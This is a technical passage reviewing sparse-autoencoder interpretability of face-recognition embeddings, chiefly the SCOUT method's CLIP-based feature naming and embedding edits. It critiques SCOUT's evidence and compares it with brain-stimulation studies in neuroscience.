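The versions differ in how they keep most features inactive. The oldest adds a penalty λ|z| for each active feature, which makes all the activations too small. If the correct activation is a, minimising (a − z)² + λ|z| gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that should be 1 comes out as 0.8, and one that should be 0.3 comes out as 0.1. A newer version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

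*Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates* (2024) applied one type of sparse autoencoder to face embeddings. In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) released a software library with four types of sparse autoencoder and tried it on AdaFace, a convolutional network, and SwinFace, a transformer. For each feature, the library can find the photographs in a dataset that activate it most, or construct an image that does so. A person then has to decide from these pictures what the feature means, which carries the risks of judging a unit by the images that activate it most.

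*SCOUT*, from the same university in Ljubljana, automates the naming and adds a way to edit embeddings. The researchers used four face networks, two convolutional and two transformers, each with an embedding of 512 numbers. For each network, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to about 17 million embeddings, set so that an average of 32 features were active per face.

They explain the method with the concept "bald". First, CLIP scores every photograph against phrases such as "bald person" and "visible scalp", and against opposites such as "thick hair". The program takes the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest. For each feature it calculates

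S = share of the bald group in which it is active − share of the other group in which it is active

A feature active in 900 of the bald photographs and 40 of the others would have S = 0.84. The program keeps the ten features with the highest S. It then finds the 10,000 people whose photographs activate each feature most, and rejects the feature if CLIP classifies fewer than 80% of those photographs as showing a bald person.

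To edit a face, one takes the chosen feature's vector d, scaled to length 1, and adds some of it to the original embedding x:

x′ = (x + αd) / |x + αd|

α sets the strength of the edit, and the division restores the length to 1. A separate network, trained to reconstruct faces from embeddings, turns x′ into a picture. CLIP compares this picture with one made from the unedited embedding, using phrases that had no part in choosing the feature. With α = 0.4, the baldness score rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the face network. For four other concepts, the researchers also used a second, independently trained image generator, and the scores changed in the same direction.

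### What the edits establish

The researchers then tested whether edited embeddings still matched other photographs of the same person. They set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of different people matched, and edited one embedding in each pair with α = 1, a much stronger edit than in the baldness example. They repeated this with every feature, not just the named ones.

| Face network | Missed matches, no edit | Average feature | Worst feature | Cosine of reconstruction with original |
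|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% | 0.774 |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% | 0.810 |
| ArcFace, convolutional | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% | 0.769 |
| CosFace, transformer | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% | 0.828 |

Missed matches rose by at most 0.5 percentage points, or 15 of the 3,000 same-person pairs in the standard test for LFW, the test collection. The researchers take this as a sign that the edits preserve identity.

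Much of this result follows from the geometry. If d is at right angles to the original embedding, the edited one has a cosine similarity to it of

1 / √(1 + α²)

The edited embedding's similarity to the original is 0.93 for α = 0.4 and 0.71 for α = 1. If another photograph of the same person has a similarity of 0.71 to the original and its embedding is at right angles to d, its similarity to the strongly edited embedding is still 0.50. That is probably well above the threshold, since most pairs of different people have a similarity close to zero. Nearly any direction would pass this test, including a random one, and the paper doesn't compare its results with random directions. A stricter threshold would be more informative, as would counting false matches between different people who have both been made "bald".

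The comparison with older editing methods has a similar problem. StyleCLIP, which edits the picture and then runs it through the face network again, could produce slightly more baldness, but the similarity to the original fell to 0.49, against 0.91 for SCOUT. However, SCOUT's score compares the embeddings before and after adding the vector, without running the decoded picture through the face network, so it leaves out a step that lowered StyleCLIP's score.

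The sparse features also leave out much of each embedding. A cosine of 0.77 to 0.83 between the reconstruction and the original means that even with the best rescaling, the reconstruction misses between 31% and 41% of the embedding's squared length. The two are only a little more similar than two photographs of the same person are, on average, in the ArcFace model that Leroy and colleagues tested. The FaceMINT autoencoders reconstructed embeddings almost perfectly, but they used 65,536 features with 200 or 400 active per face, which is not very sparse for a list of 512 numbers. The SCOUT edits keep the part that the reconstruction misses, because the program adds d to the original embedding. But some of what distinguishes individuals may be in that part, where the 8,192 features don't capture it.

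A more serious weakness is that CLIP both selects the photographs that define "bald" and later scores whether the edited face is balder. Using different phrases guards against a quirk of wording, but not against a mistaken association in CLIP. If CLIP scores older men as somewhat bald, the program could select a feature for older men, make the decoded face older and more masculine, and receive a high score. Bărbălau and colleagues tried to use CLIP scores to find features for sex in CLIP's own embeddings but failed to identify the relevant ones, though their selection rule was simpler than SCOUT's. Human ratings of the edited faces for baldness, age and sex would provide a better check.

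Bărbălau and colleagues also found that how well erasure works depends on which vectors are used. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another, the vectors d, for rebuilding the embedding. Erasing sex with the detecting weights reduced the skew in search results to 0.035, compared with 0.067 for the rebuilding vectors. SCOUT uses the rebuilding vectors, which may suit adding a feature better than removing one. SCOUT does not assume that a negative α produces the opposite of a concept, so its experiments can't show what happens when a face network loses its information about baldness.

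The edited pictures themselves are weak evidence about whether the face network uses an attribute. The decoder that produces them is a separate network trained afterwards, much like a probe that outputs pictures. When the picture becomes bald, this shows that the decoder reads baldness from the edited direction. Only the matching test bears on whether the face network relies on that direction to recognise people. Because the edits change only the final embedding, they also cannot show whether earlier layers used baldness to identify the person.

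### Recording from face cells, and stimulating them

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulties with the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* traces the parallel from the first recordings of face cells, neurons in the monkey brain that respond to faces. Like probes, these recordings show what information is present. Later studies of people found that many parts of the visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of this information predicts how people categorise the object.

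Researchers then changed how monkeys and human patients perceived faces by stimulating, silencing or damaging face-selective areas. This is good evidence that these areas contribute to perception, but it doesn't show what they compute. Stimulating an area could distort perception whether the area detects that a face is present, measures its shape or passes on signals from elsewhere. The paper therefore distinguishes causal relevance, meaning that a change to a part affects behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the part does.

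Even causal relevance can be hard to establish. Suddenly silencing a certain brain area in zebra finches disrupts their song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the area, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on it. In language models, removing a part can instead understate its importance, because later parts sometimes compensate. If removing part of a face network has a small effect on face matching, that part could still contribute, while a large effect could come from disrupting the layers that follow.

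The paper's remedy is to state in advance what a part of the network is supposed to do, and to derive predictions that a rival account would not make. For example, a direction in a middle layer might track head angle. If the network uses this direction to correct its measurements of the nose and jaw, shifting the representation of a frontal face along it should distort the later measurements in a way that depends on the size of the shift, without affecting hair colour. If the direction is only a by-product, the later measurements should barely change.

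The paper also treats the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a feature or a group of directions, as a hypothesis. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights learned different individual features, although each set of features spanned much the same space. EMPATH's hidden units were similarly arbitrary mixtures within a stable space. For SCOUT, one could retrain the autoencoder on the same embeddings several times and check whether a "bald" feature with the same direction appears each time.

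Editing with SCOUT resembles brain stimulation, since in both, researchers add activity and look for an effect. But a neuroscientist who stimulates a face area can ask the patient what changed, and so gets a report from the brain that was stimulated, whereas SCOUT measures the change with a decoder and CLIP. The closest equivalent of the patient's report is the face network's own decision about which photographs match. A fuller test would edit a middle layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether that decision changes.
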